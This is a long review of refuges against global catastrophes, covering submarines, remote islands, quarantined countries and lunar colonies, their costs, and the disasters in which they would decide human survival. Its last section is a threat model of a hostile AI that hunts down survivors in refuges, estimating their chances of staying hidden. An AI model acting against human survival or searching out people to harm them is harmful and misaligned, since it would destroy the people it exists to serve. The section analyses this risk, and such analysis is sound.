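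Turchin and Green's main example was the American Ohio class, which carries 155 people and 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. Without the missiles there would be room for 1,416 tons of supplies, which would last the crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. Halving the allowance would stretch the supplies to ten years, but Turchin and Green estimated that a submarine could go only about five years without an overhaul in port. The longest known time underwater is about three months, and their own price list gives a converted submarine only six months of independence.

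The cheapest submarine refuge would keep military submarines on their normal duties, stock them with seeds, books and survival equipment, and add women to their crews, which probably have too few to found a population. The next step would be to convert a retired boat, paint it yellow to show its peaceful purpose, and give it an international crew, perhaps under the United Nations flag. Later steps include purpose-built submarines, a giant "ark" for thousands of people, and a fleet in which each boat has its own port island.

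Their prices are rough and sometimes inconsistent. They put a purpose-built submarine at $2 billion, although the newest American missile submarines cost about $6 billion each and theirs would have a titanium hull and a second reactor. Ten purpose-built submarines cost $100 billion in the list, five times what ten would cost at $2 billion each. The ark costs $20 billion in the list but up to $100 billion in the text. The prices of the early steps are more believable because those steps rely on existing boats.

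### Islands and quarantined countries

People sheltering in a submarine would eventually have to come ashore, and in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) the same two researchers considered where. They wanted an island several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile soil, fresh water, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high for protection from giant waves. They thought only a few of Earth's approximately one million islands might qualify.

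One advantage of islands is that people already live on them and feed themselves. Turchin and Green cited New Caledonia and American Samoa, where quarantine prevented any deaths from the 1918 influenza. But migrating birds can carry disease, ships full of infected people may arrive, and an airstrip that brings in evacuees can also bring in the infection. Turchin and Green suggested combining an island with a bunker and a submarine so that each covers weaknesses in the others.

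A whole country can also partly serve as a refuge. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams, who argued that China and Western Australia were successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. China is neither small nor remote, which suggests that strict infection control can sometimes replace distance. A refuge of this size would also keep its industry and most of its skills. COVID-19 was a mild test, though, because the rest of the world could still trade, make vaccines and keep order.

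### The Moon and Mars

A refuge in space would be the farthest from any disaster on Earth and by far the most expensive. Jebari started from an estimate of $35 billion to build a lunar base for four people and $7.35 billion a year to run it. He multiplied both figures by twenty to get about $700 billion for 80 colonists and about $150 billion a year, and thought the true cost might be two or three times higher. Colonists would share some of the equipment, so costs might rise less steeply than their number, but his figure leaves out the industry that would make the colony self-sufficient. It is also uncertain whether children could grow up healthy in low gravity.

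Baum and colleagues suggested cutting the cost by adding refuges to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit. This makes sense for any base that others have already decided to build, but the base would not be a refuge until it could operate without supplies from Earth.

In the next table, the prices for submarines come from Turchin and Green, and the price for the Moon comes from Jebari.

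| Refuge | Main protection | People | Time without outside help | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently staffed underground refuge | Infection, fallout, unforeseen disasters | Enough to repopulate the Earth | Indefinite if self-sufficient | "A fraction" of a space colony |
| Navy submarines with more women, seeds and tools | Infection, fallout, attack | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
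| One converted submarine | The same | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One purpose-built submarine | The same | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| Ten submarines with port islands | The same, plus a place to rebuild | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |
| Remote inhabited island | Infection, looters, some famines | 100–1,000 | Indefinite | No general estimate |
| Moon colony | Disasters confined to the Earth | 80 | Indefinite only with its own industry | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year |

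A converted submarine carrying 200 people would cost about $5 million per person, while a Moon colony would cost almost $9 billion per person before running costs. The Moon colony would therefore have to be far more likely to save humanity, or work in many more disasters, to justify its price.

### A poor price per life, perhaps a good one per extinction

Paying for a refuge is like paying for insurance, since it will probably never be used. Beckstead called refuges' expected cost per life saved unimpressive, but thought their cost per future generation allowed to exist could conceivably be impressive.

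In an online discussion of bunkers, one participant used the costs of comparable projects to price an "ultimate bunker" at between $200 million and $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. Another started from the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, and calculated that 0.00269 per cent fell in the years 2031 to 2050. If a bunker halved that risk, it would remove 0.001345 percentage points. The commenter converted the price range into a single figure of $398 million. At that rate, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $3 billion.

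Suppose the bunker holds a hundred people, all of whom would otherwise have died. It would save an expected 100 × 0.00001345, or about 0.0013, lives among people now living, at about $300 billion per life. The cost per life is far lower if future people are counted. Jebari cited the astronomer Carl Sagan's point that trillions of people may yet be born if humanity lasts ten million years. If the number is one trillion, the bunker would allow about 13 million of them to live in expectation, at about $30 each. This estimate assumes that the hundred survivors repopulate the Earth.

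The figure of $398 million is questionable because it comes from averaging the reciprocal of the cost, which gives great weight to the chance that the bunker turns out cheap. The commenter treated $200 million and $20 billion as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which has a median of $2 billion and a mean of about $10 billion. A funder who has to finish the bunker whatever it costs should divide the expected benefit by the mean cost instead, which gives a benefit per dollar 25 times lower.

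The next table shows the reduction in risk per billion dollars for different costs and assumed risks, if the bunker halves the risk over twenty years. Entries are in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Assumed source of the risk | Risk over the period | At $398 million | At $2 billion | At $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the superforecasters' figure | 0.0000027% | 0.00034 | 0.000067 | 0.000013 |
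| Superforecasters | 0.0027% | 0.34 | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| Conference survey of 2008 | 0.44% | 55 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Toby Ord | 0.61% | 76 | 15 | 3.0 |

The last two rows convert long-run estimates reported in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The median participant at a conference on global catastrophes put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2 per cent by 2100. The philosopher Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3 per cent over a century. His figure includes permanent ruin as well as extinction, so it somewhat overstates the risk of extinction.

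A $10 billion bunker would be more cost-effective under Ord's risk estimate than a $398 million one under the superforecasters' estimate. The commenter thought the superforecasters had overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, and guessed that they had overestimated the biological risk as well. The assumption that a bunker would halve the risk matters just as much, and whether it holds depends on the disaster.

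The commenter also questioned how much would be lost. If humans died out but other animals survived, another intelligent species might evolve. If this takes 132 million years on average and the Earth stays habitable for another billion, the chance that it never happens is e^(−1000/132), or about 1 in 2,000. Almost all human extinctions from disease would then be temporary setbacks. But the 132 million years comes from doubling the time since the last mass extinction, and a species like ours has evolved only once in the Earth's history, which isn't enough to show that it would happen again or how soon.

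### Who would pay?

Shulman and Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes. They considered a set of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion over a decade. If these measures cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, the reduced risk to American lives would be worth at least $646 billion.

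Refuges fail this test because they save so few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 per cent a decade, and the US Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million. A converted submarine would cost about $1 billion. Even if it saved all 200 people aboard in every such catastrophe, its benefit over a decade would be 200 × $11.8 million × 0.0185, or about $44 million. Almost nobody would buy a refuge for their own safety, because it would have room for so few people.

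Shulman and Thornley called refuges a "pure longtermist good", one that does little for the present generation but improves humanity's long-term prospects. They thought democratic governments should spend on such goods only what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for later generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. That would more than pay for one converted submarine a year, but it would cover less than 2 per cent of the yearly running costs of Jebari's Moon colony.

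American agencies have already counted this kind of moral concern. The Department of Justice considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Some evidence suggests that people are concerned about extinction too. In one survey, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when the researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

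These answers show what people disapprove of, not what they would pay to prevent. The $5 is an illustration, and the one fund-raising record that Turchin and Green mention is discouraging. Sentinel, a proposed telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, attracted $1–3 million a year towards a goal of $450 million. Shulman and Thornley partly answer this by arguing that some people will contribute only if they know others must too. Taxes, unlike charities, can guarantee this.

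Turchin and Green suggested selling tickets for places on a submarine, or making a reality television show about it. They conceded that tickets might not be ideal for preparedness, because the people who could afford them would not necessarily have the skills or be the right age to found a population.

### Would an escape for a few weaken prevention?

Economists call it "moral hazard" when people take less care to avoid a loss because they are protected from its consequences. One critic in an online discussion argued that refuges, from bunkers to Mars colonies, create this problem: wealthy people who can buy a way out have less reason to help prevent engineered pandemics or AI disasters, and everyone else depends on their money and influence. The critic wanted the money for refuges to go to measures that protect the whole public.

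One reply is that a refuge of Hanson's kind would be a miserable escape. A rich owner would lose a fortune and have to hunt and gather among a hundred strangers, and so would have every reason to avoid that. The original objection has more force against private bunkers for shorter emergencies, whose owners can expect to come out to a world that still works.

The answer also depends on who gets the places. An international crew serving in rotation would give politicians and billionaires no private escape. Selling places would create the group that the critic fears. Providing public shelters for nearly everyone, as Switzerland does, removes the gap between people with shelter and people without.

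The low cost of refuges is another reason to worry less that they would take money from prevention. Spending $5 per American a year for ten years would come to $16.5 billion, about 4 per cent of the cost of Shulman and Thornley's set of preventive measures. Turchin and Green, however, called refuges "Plan B" and warned that a large submarine project could draw money and attention away from better projects, such as asteroid defence or making AI safe. It could also take 10 to 30 years to complete and be obsolete by then.

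A darker version of the objection is that someone with a safe refuge could threaten the rest of the world with a catastrophe, or cause one in the hope of being the only survivor. Turchin and Green thought submarines safer than bunkers in this respect, because normally only large states can obtain them while anybody can dig a bunker, but they allowed that dictators or billionaires might pay for their own submarines. Leaders of nuclear states have had bunkers since the Cold War without starting a nuclear war, which is mildly reassuring, though we don't know whether they would have been more careful without them.

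### What exists in 2026

Switzerland comes closest to sheltering a whole population. *How to survive the apocalypse, according to the world's best doomsday preppers* (Taylor, 2026) reports that at the end of 2024 the country announced plans to renovate its 360,000 underground shelters, which have room for more than nine million people. A 1963 law gives every citizen the right to a place in a shelter. Helsinki has built large underground spaces that people use as swimming pools and restaurants in normal times, which helps pay for the spaces and keep them in working order.

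These shelters are meant for surviving a war, with no plan for repopulating the world. Beckstead reported that the Swiss shelters held food for four and a half months. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers meant to keep its government running. One of them, Mount Weather, was originally for men only. Another, beneath a West Virginia resort, was secret until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, which suggests that Hanson's secret rooms might also be discovered.

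Private bunkers are mostly meant for shorter emergencies such as floods, unrest or a dirty bomb. Taylor quotes a British builder who charges about £100,000 to secure an existing basement and at least £500,000 for a new underground bunker. A few commercial projects have been more ambitious. Beckstead described an American company, Vivos, that planned shelter for 6,000 people with a year's food and a store of sperm and eggs.

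There has been less progress on refuges meant to help humanity recover. One volunteer working group drafted a provisional plan for a refuge against a wide range of disasters and sought technical help. It reported that funders might be interested if a good team and a workable plan came together. The Svalbard vault in Norway stores seeds, one of the supplies a recovering population would need. Navy submarines are isolated, but they carry food for a few months and their crews have included few women. Turchin and Green's cheapest proposal, at $1–100 million, would fill some of these gaps by putting more women, seeds and tools aboard boats that already go to sea.

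## In which catastrophes would a refuge decide whether humanity survives?

We can't judge whether a refuge is worth its price without knowing how often it would make the difference between human survival and extinction. Beckstead reviewed the proposed catastrophes and doubted that it would do so often. He thought most of them would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave enough people outside to recover without it.

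He described building a refuge as a bet on three things:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They can then help civilisation recover in ways that people outside could not manage without them.

A refuge saves humanity only if the catastrophe happens, the refuge comes through it, and the people outside fail to recover, so the chance that it saves humanity is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century, and the refuge would come through half the time. If everybody outside were sure to die, the refuge would have a 1 in 200 chance of saving humanity. If people outside had only a 1 in 50 chance of failing to recover, that chance would fall to 1 in 10,000.

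Even 1 in 10,000 is too high, because a disaster that kills everyone outside the refuge is probably worse than average and so more likely to kill the people inside. The commenter who priced a bunker at $398 million assumed that it would halve the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic. To do that, the bunker would have to keep its occupants alive in half of the pandemics that killed everyone else, including islanders and submarine crews.

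### Too strong, too weak or too lasting

Beckstead took his list of disasters from seven books and papers, including Hanson's and Jebari's. He left out slow changes, such as a decline in fertility or the rise of a totalitarian state. He also left out combinations of disasters, because the chance of two independent disasters is very small. That is reasonable for an engineered pandemic followed by an asteroid, which is one published scenario, but less so for war, because losing states may use nuclear and biological weapons together, as in the worst case Rodriguez considered.

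The table gives his classes and his verdict on each.

| Class | Disasters | Would a refuge decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, runaway nanotechnology, physics accidents, the shutdown of a simulated universe | No, the people inside would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, enough people outside would survive |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | No, the damage would outlast the stay |
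| Sole-survivor case | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Yes in principle, but he doubted that the case could arise |
| Food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Perhaps, if isolation protected the food |
| Social collapse | Extremely bad pandemics and wars | Perhaps, if the group stayed organised |

Some disasters count as overkill because a powerful enemy could track down any survivors, which was his reason for including runaway AI. Others would destroy the refuge along with everything else, such as runaway nanotechnology, in which machines copy themselves until they have consumed all living matter. Only earthquakes and hurricanes clearly count as underkill, since even the largest physically possible ones would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Most of the remaining disasters would leave many people alive at first, and the outcome would depend on whether they could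 then feed themselves.

Beckstead wrote only a few lines about lasting environmental damage, and Turchin and Green offer a partial reply. They suggest that if the climate jumped to an average of about 60°C, people might still live on the Himalayan plateau between 4,000 and 6,000 metres, or on mountainous islands near the poles, and could spread out again if the climate later cooled. A gamma-ray burst (a flash of radiation from a distant stellar explosion) would also do less direct harm to islands on the side of the Earth facing away from it. So a refuge can help with this kind of damage if the damage fades before the supplies run out. But people could live on the surface in these places, and some already do, so the examples support protecting those communities more than digging a bunker.

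### People who would survive without a plan

Beckstead's main argument against purpose-built refuges is that the world already has many unintended ones. Besides the Swiss shelters, there are government bunkers in at least nine countries, including Russia, France and Norway. By 2010 the American company Radius Engineering had built 1,100 private shelters, which it advertised for stays of six months to five years, and it estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to them. The United States also had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014.

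The advocacy group Survival International also counts more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples. Critics dispute the word "uncontacted", because outsiders have met most of these groups at least once and have sometimes oppressed them. The groups all prefer to be left alone. They already live without electricity, fuel or imported food, so the failure of those systems would hardly affect them. Beckstead thought that a catastrophe a refuge could withstand would be very unlikely to kill all of them at once. Any part they played in the survival of the species would depend on everyone else respecting their wish for isolation.

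Each of these refuges has weaknesses, such as short supplies or crews with few women, but humanity needs only one group to survive, and the groups differ so much that few disasters would kill them all. An uncontacted people does not need the food that a Swiss family would run out of, and a submarine crew would escape fallout that might reach a remote village. This is close to Jebari's principle that safety barriers should differ from one another, which the existing refuges satisfy although nobody planned it.

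### The last people alive

The strongest argument for refuges is the case in which their occupants are the only survivors. Hanson, Matheny and Jebari all had this case in mind when they discussed the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth. Beckstead looked for a disaster that would produce it. He excluded nuclear war, citing a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population within thirty days. He excluded conventional war because he could not see how two armies would destroy each other's last people and last food at the same moment. The remaining candidates were pandemics and cobalt bombs.

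Beckstead cited the immunologist Peter Doherty, who thought no pandemic was likely to end the species, since people survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern medicine. The argument is good for natural diseases but weaker for a pathogen designed to kill. Beckstead accepted that such a pathogen might be possible, but he thought it would be extremely hard for one to kill everyone outside a refuge, because many other people also live in isolation.

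Beckstead found a narrower claim more plausible, that people in a refuge might be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced society. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that industrial civilisation grew out of particular European habits of science and manufacture, and might never have arisen elsewhere. If Mokyr is right, survivors who knew modern science would have a better chance of rebuilding industry than those who did not, though Beckstead thought even they might fail.

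On Mokyr's view, Jebari's refuge would be more valuable than Hanson's, provided that its residents could also feed themselves. Hanson's hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers would be good at staying alive but would bring no scientific tradition with them. Jebari wanted to stock a refuge with manuals, solar cells and databases holding as much science and culture as possible, so that survivors could rebuild without relying on coal and oil.

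A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a cobalt casing, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. The physicist Leó Szilárd described the idea in 1950 and argued that it could cause human extinction. Most of the radiation from ordinary fallout fades within weeks, but cobalt-60 takes 5.26 years to lose half its strength. Jebari thought that lethal levels would last about sixty years, by which time the radiation would have fallen to about 1/2,700 of its original strength. A submarine with five years of food would have to surface when the radiation was still about half as strong as at the start, and Beckstead noted that existing shelters rarely hold more than about a year's food, so only a refuge that could grow its own food for decades would help.

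Beckstead doubted that a cobalt bomb could kill everyone. In a 1950 analysis, James Arnold was unsure whether the cobalt would absorb the neutrons as intended, and thought the radioactive material was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Unpublished work by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Beckstead's at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion. Nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb. Jebari thought any nuclear state could make one, but even then, uneven fallout would leave habitable places on the surface.

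### Hunger and collapse

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war threaten everybody mainly by putting so much dust or smoke into the air that crops fail. Even then, Beckstead thought extinction might be extremely unlikely. The Toba supervolcano in Indonesia erupted about 74,000 years ago, and many similar eruptions over the past tens of millions of years did not wipe out our ancestors. Fewer people today can hunt or farm, but humanity has far better technology and larger stores of food.

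A refuge would add little to the world's existing food stores. A person who lives on grain needs about 0.6 kilograms a day, so a hundred people would eat about 220 tonnes in ten years. A large grain elevator might hold 10,000 tonnes, enough to feed about 4,500 people for ten years if they kept it dry.

In a long food shortage, survival could depend on how people share the food. Suppose stocks would feed everybody for one year, but crops fail for five. If people shared equally, they would all starve after a year, whereas a fifth of them could live on the same food until the harvests returned. Beckstead thought that fighting, or pressure to share fairly, might prevent any group from keeping enough, and that a secret, isolated and well-stocked refuge might then be the only place where food lasted. But any armed group that seized a grain elevator and held it would also survive, and so might a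 remote community of survivalists. The refuge would decide whether humanity survives only if every such group in the world failed.

A social collapse would leave even more people alive outside refuges. Beckstead thought it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive the catastrophe that caused it. One in 10,000 of eight billion is 800,000 people, the number who survive the worst war Rodriguez considered, and a hundred-person refuge would hold one in every 8,000 of them. Most farms, houses, mines and warehouses would still be standing. Hanson's hunter-gatherers and farmers would have useful skills, but so would many of the other survivors.

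A refuge's advantage might be that it has everything in one place. Its residents would know one another and have food, tools and the right skills, while survivors elsewhere might have some of these things but be unable to find the people who had the rest. Beckstead thought this was the argument that advocates of refuges should develop. Turchin and Green report that Jebari later made a similar point at a 2017 workshop in Gothenburg, saying that refuges would matter for passing on culture and as places where survivors could gather, even if many people were alive elsewhere.

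The advantages that Beckstead singled out, isolation and coordination, conflict with each other. A refuge has to stay hidden to keep its food in a famine, but scattered survivors have to be able to find it if it is to help them organise. A refuge could do both in turn by staying closed through the worst months and then announcing itself by radio. It would need enough supplies to wait, and its residents would have to trust the strangers who answered.

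Beckstead would have spent money on other measures before refuges. He listed ordinary measures against biological and nuclear weapons, adding to the skills, equipment and food that any survivors would need, and testing ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster. He called this a conjecture and did not work out the case for it. One clear advantage is that these measures would help in the many catastrophes that leave millions alive, while a small refuge matters only in the few that leave almost nobody.

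### Disasters that nobody has foreseen

Jebari wanted refuges as protection against unforeseen disasters, so his case does not depend on any item in Beckstead's list. He argued that Cold War shelters would not be enough because they were built to save as many people as possible or keep a government running. Beckstead replied that known disasters almost never leave a refuge's residents as the only survivors, and that we should expect the same of unknown ones.

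This reply is weaker than it looks. Apart from Hanson's earthquakes and hurricanes, Beckstead's list has fourteen entries. He discussed two of them at length, pandemics and nuclear war with cobalt bombs, because they came close to being cases where only people in a refuge would survive. If unforeseen disasters resembled the known ones, a refuge might decide humanity's survival in about one in seven. The list also came from research on threats to the whole species, so disasters too strong for any refuge may be over-represented in it. Jebari's argument has a gap too, since he pointed out that the number of people and their spread over most of the planet's land already act as a safety factor. That safety factor also protects against unforeseen disasters, at no cost.

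Turchin and Green accepted most of Beckstead's analysis, including his view that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to help. They thought raising the chance of survival by even one percentage point would be worth considering, especially as nobody has a working plan against some of the largest risks. If a refuge prevented one extinction in a hundred, it would lower the chance of extinction by 2100, which superforecasters put at 1 per cent, by 0.01 percentage points.

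Baum and colleagues thought that refuges showed "much promise" and asked how to make them survive. Their standard that a refuge should not depend on the surface answers part of Beckstead's objection. Uncontacted peoples, islanders and armed groups with grain all live on the surface, and submarine crews return to it after about three months. If something made the whole surface deadly for a few years, all these groups would be vulnerable, but a surface-independent refuge would not. However, Baum and colleagues identified few disasters that would make the whole surface deadly and then fade. Better engineering makes a refuge more likely to survive, but doesn't affect whether anyone outside it does.

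### Two years of closed borders

Beckstead wrote before COVID-19, when nobody had seen a modern state try to keep a pandemic out for years. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) defined a pandemic refuge as a place that avoids significant harm from a pandemic. They distinguished closed refuges, which have no contact with the outside, from open ones, which keep some trade and travel under strict controls, and counted China and Western Australia as open.

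By 18 January 2022 China had reported 0.39 deaths from COVID-19 per 100,000 people, while the United States had reported 255. An independent estimate for China by the University of Washington was similar, at 0.36, although outside observers had suspected under-reporting. Western Australia had reported 0.34 deaths per 100,000, about nine deaths in total, compared with 25 per 100,000 in the state of Victoria.

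The pandemic began in China, which has land borders with fourteen countries. Western Australia is remote but shares a border with the rest of Australia, and it kept exporting iron ore throughout. Baum and Adams thought China and Western Australia both had a centralised government, an ability to cut themselves off, strong group feeling and a strong wish to keep the virus out. Western Australia also had a long record of strict quarantine, and its economy depended on mining rather than tourism.

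Both refuges weakened when the far more infectious Omicron variant arrived. Western Australia relaxed its border slightly in February 2022 and opened it on 2 March, after widespread vaccination had made infection much less dangerous. Hong Kong suffered many deaths, and Shanghai's strict lockdown caused food shortages. China gave up its policy in December 2022. Baum and Adams suggested that no open refuge may be able to hold out against a virus as infectious as Omicron, and that China could have closed itself completely only at great cost to the world economy.

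People would accept much harsher controls in a deadlier pandemic, but if the disease got into a refuge, it might disable the officials and doctors on whom the controls depend. COVID-19 had killed about 1.9 per cent of people with confirmed infections by the end of 2021, compared with 11 per cent in the SARS outbreak of 2003 and an estimated 15 per cent for smallpox. Baum and Adams thought their evidence gave at most limited support to refuges in general, because China and Western Australia began to isolate themselves only after the COVID-19 pandemic had started.

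On Beckstead's question, the evidence supports the idea of refuges but counts against small purpose-built ones. If a country can keep out a severe pandemic, the survivors include millions of people with hospitals, factories and universities, so a refuge of a hundred people in a mine would not decide whether humanity survives. It would matter only in a pandemic that every country failed to keep out.

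### Which islands?

Before COVID-19, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson had begun to ask which countries would make the best refuges. Their paper *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020) compared twenty island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. It scored each one in nine areas that bear on resilience, including location, population and resources. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third, "with other nations all well behind", as quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa’s ark*.

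Boyd and Wilson listed several things that the scores left out, including how fast a government could close its borders after the first reports from abroad. They were also unsure how to weight the nine areas, and whether to prefer large islands within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island. Nobody had asked the inhabitants whether they wanted their country to be a refuge for humanity.

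They later ranked twenty islands again on fourteen factors, such as education, military capability and health security. According to Newswise, the top five were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba. Baum and Adams listed the top ten alongside their COVID-19 deaths up to 18 January 2022, which allows a test of the ranking.

| Island state, from the highest ranked | Reported deaths per 100,000 | Estimated deaths per 100,000 |
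|---|---|---|
| Australia | 11 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 1 |
| Iceland | 12 | 18 |
| Japan | 15 | 56 |
| Cuba | 74 | 110 |
| Sri Lanka | 71 | 84 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 228 | 340 |
| Malta | 98 | 119 |
| Jamaica | 85 | 155 |
| The Bahamas | 183 | 273 |

The order matches the reported deaths closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Boyd and Wilson had already seen the first nine months of the pandemic when they published, so the order was not purely a prediction. The top four are also rich countries with good hospitals, which would have lowered their deaths even with open borders. Being an island is not enough to prevent heavy losses, since Trinidad and Tobago lost nearly as large a share of its people as the United States.

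Closing a country's borders is expensive, and a government has to decide before it knows how bad the disease will be. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* uses a model to compare the cost of closure with the value of the years of healthy life saved. Under some plausible conditions, closing an island state's borders is worthwhile if it has some chance of working. The result depends mainly on how many people the pandemic would otherwise kill. A longer closure or a larger loss of trade raises the number of deaths needed to justify closing.

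A nuclear winter is different because no government can keep out the soot. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, concluded that some island states in the Southern Hemisphere might survive and be well placed to help a collapsed civilisation restart. The ocean keeps islands milder, and the Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again ranked well, and could grow enough food for their people. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu produce a large surplus of food but have too little industry to maintain a modern society without trade. Indonesia might be politically unstable.

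Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (*No Place to Hide?*, 2026) reviewed 152 studies of what makes places resilient to nuclear war, asteroids, eruptions, pandemics and continent-wide loss of electricity. They found no place resilient to all of these. Australia did best across the widest range of catastrophes, and Tasmania might be a refuge within it. But Australia is an ally of the United States, which could make it a target, and it would still need trade. New Zealand has active volcanoes and little industry. In a nuclear winter, frost could damage most drinking-water systems north of latitude 25°, which is a worry for Iceland.

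The agreement between this review and the island rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because Boyd co-wrote the review, which draws on his studies with Wilson. Jehn and colleagues chose countries partly by counting how often the literature mentioned them, and they warned readers to treat the results as illustrations. They also pointed out that the most isolated places tend to have the least industry and depend most on imports, a conflict that no ranking can remove.

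The review also found that more democratic island states controlled their borders more effectively during COVID-19 and had fewer deaths. Among countries that are not islands, those with less inequality had fewer excess deaths. China is an obvious exception on democracy, and the places that did well share many other advantages. Still, trust and fairness can't be added to a refuge after a disaster has begun.

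This evidence strengthens Beckstead's doubts that refuges would matter in food crises. If a nuclear winter leaves Australia and New Zealand with enough food for about thirty million people, humanity does not need a hundred people in a refuge to survive. Fuel and medicine may run short in an isolated country before food does, so stockpiling fuel, spare parts and medicines in countries that might survive could help more than building a bunker.

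### A pandemic that no country could keep out

Countries can close their borders against a disease only after they notice it. An engineered pathogen that spread widely before many people fell ill could already be in Australia and New Zealand by the time the first reports came. Closing their borders would then be too late, so their high rankings would matter little. The people with the best chance of surviving would be those who had been out of contact since before the pathogen began to spread, including some submarine crews, uncontacted peoples, and the residents of a refuge that was already occupied.

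A purpose-built refuge would add most in this catastrophe, in large part because its air could be filtered. Fans push outside air through fine filters and keep the pressure indoors slightly higher than outdoors, so that air leaks out through cracks instead of in. Standard high-efficiency hospital filters stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across. A shelter with this protection need not be remote, so it could be cheaper than an island or a submarine, and a country could have many.

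Filters cannot stop an infection that enters with the residents. Jebari proposed changing the crew about once a year and quarantining newcomers for at least a few weeks. The quarantine works only if it lasts longer than the disease can stay hidden. People inside also need clean water and enough food to last until it is safe to leave, which could take years.

Mirror bacteria would be a harder test for a refuge. Nobody has made these organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some biologists fear that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise them. If so, the bacteria might harm crops and livestock as well as people, and survivors outside could lose their food even if they escaped infection. A sealed shelter that grew its own food would then have an advantage over a farm on a remote island.

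Whether that advantage would save humanity depends on how long the organism lasted outside. An ordinary pathogen may disappear once it runs out of people to infect, and the survivors can then return to an otherwise intact world, but an organism that could live in soil and water without infecting anyone might never disappear. That disaster would belong in Beckstead's category of lasting environmental damage, and the refuge would only delay extinction unless its residents developed a treatment or found resistant crops. In that case, having a few biologists and a laboratory inside might matter more than having hunter-gatherers.

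An engineered pathogen could leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors, but only under narrow conditions. It would have to get past every border and reach almost everybody, yet stay out of the sealed refuge and later fade from the world outside. The superforecasters' median estimates imply that only about one in eighty engineered pandemics that killed at least a tenth of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and in only some of those could a refuge decide whether humanity survives.

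## Could a refuge protect people from a hostile AI?

A hostile AI, meaning an AI system that acts against human survival and that people can no longer stop, might search for the people in a refuge for as long as it took to find them, or change the Earth so much that they could never come out. An engineered pathogen cannot search for a sealed shelter, and it might fade while the people inside wait. Beckstead covered the subject in one sentence, where he put runaway AI in his overkill class because "such forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

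He had in mind an AI agent that pursues its aims by itself, which is the harder case for a refuge. People can also use AI as a tool, for example to help them design a pathogen or plan a war. It is then the pathogen or the war that kills people, and a refuge works about as well as it would if nobody had used AI.

### Three things a refuge depends on

A refuge can save its residents if the danger doesn't search for survivors, so that hiding is worthwhile; if it weakens with distance or time, so that supplies need to last only a limited time; and if it leaves the Earth habitable, so that people have somewhere to go afterwards.

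| Danger | Does it look for survivors? | Does it fade? | Is the Earth habitable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or engineered pandemic | No | Usually, once it runs out of people to infect | Yes |
| Nuclear winter | No | Probably within a decade | Yes |
| Cobalt bombs | No | Within about sixty years | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Perhaps never | Uncertain |
| Hostile AI | It could | Only if it breaks down or stops | Only if its activities leave room for people |

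An AI that keeps searching would probably find a refuge eventually, even if it searches badly. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of finding a given refuge, that refuge has a 95 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years, a 37 per cent chance for a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance for a thousand years. With ten times as many refuges, each found independently, it would take only about 230 years longer for the chance that any remain hidden to fall to the same 1 in 23,000. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the discoveries are unlikely to be independent. Every occupied refuge gives off heat (about 1.5 megawatts for a hundred people who grow food under lamps), and a search method that found one refuge by its heat would probably find others.

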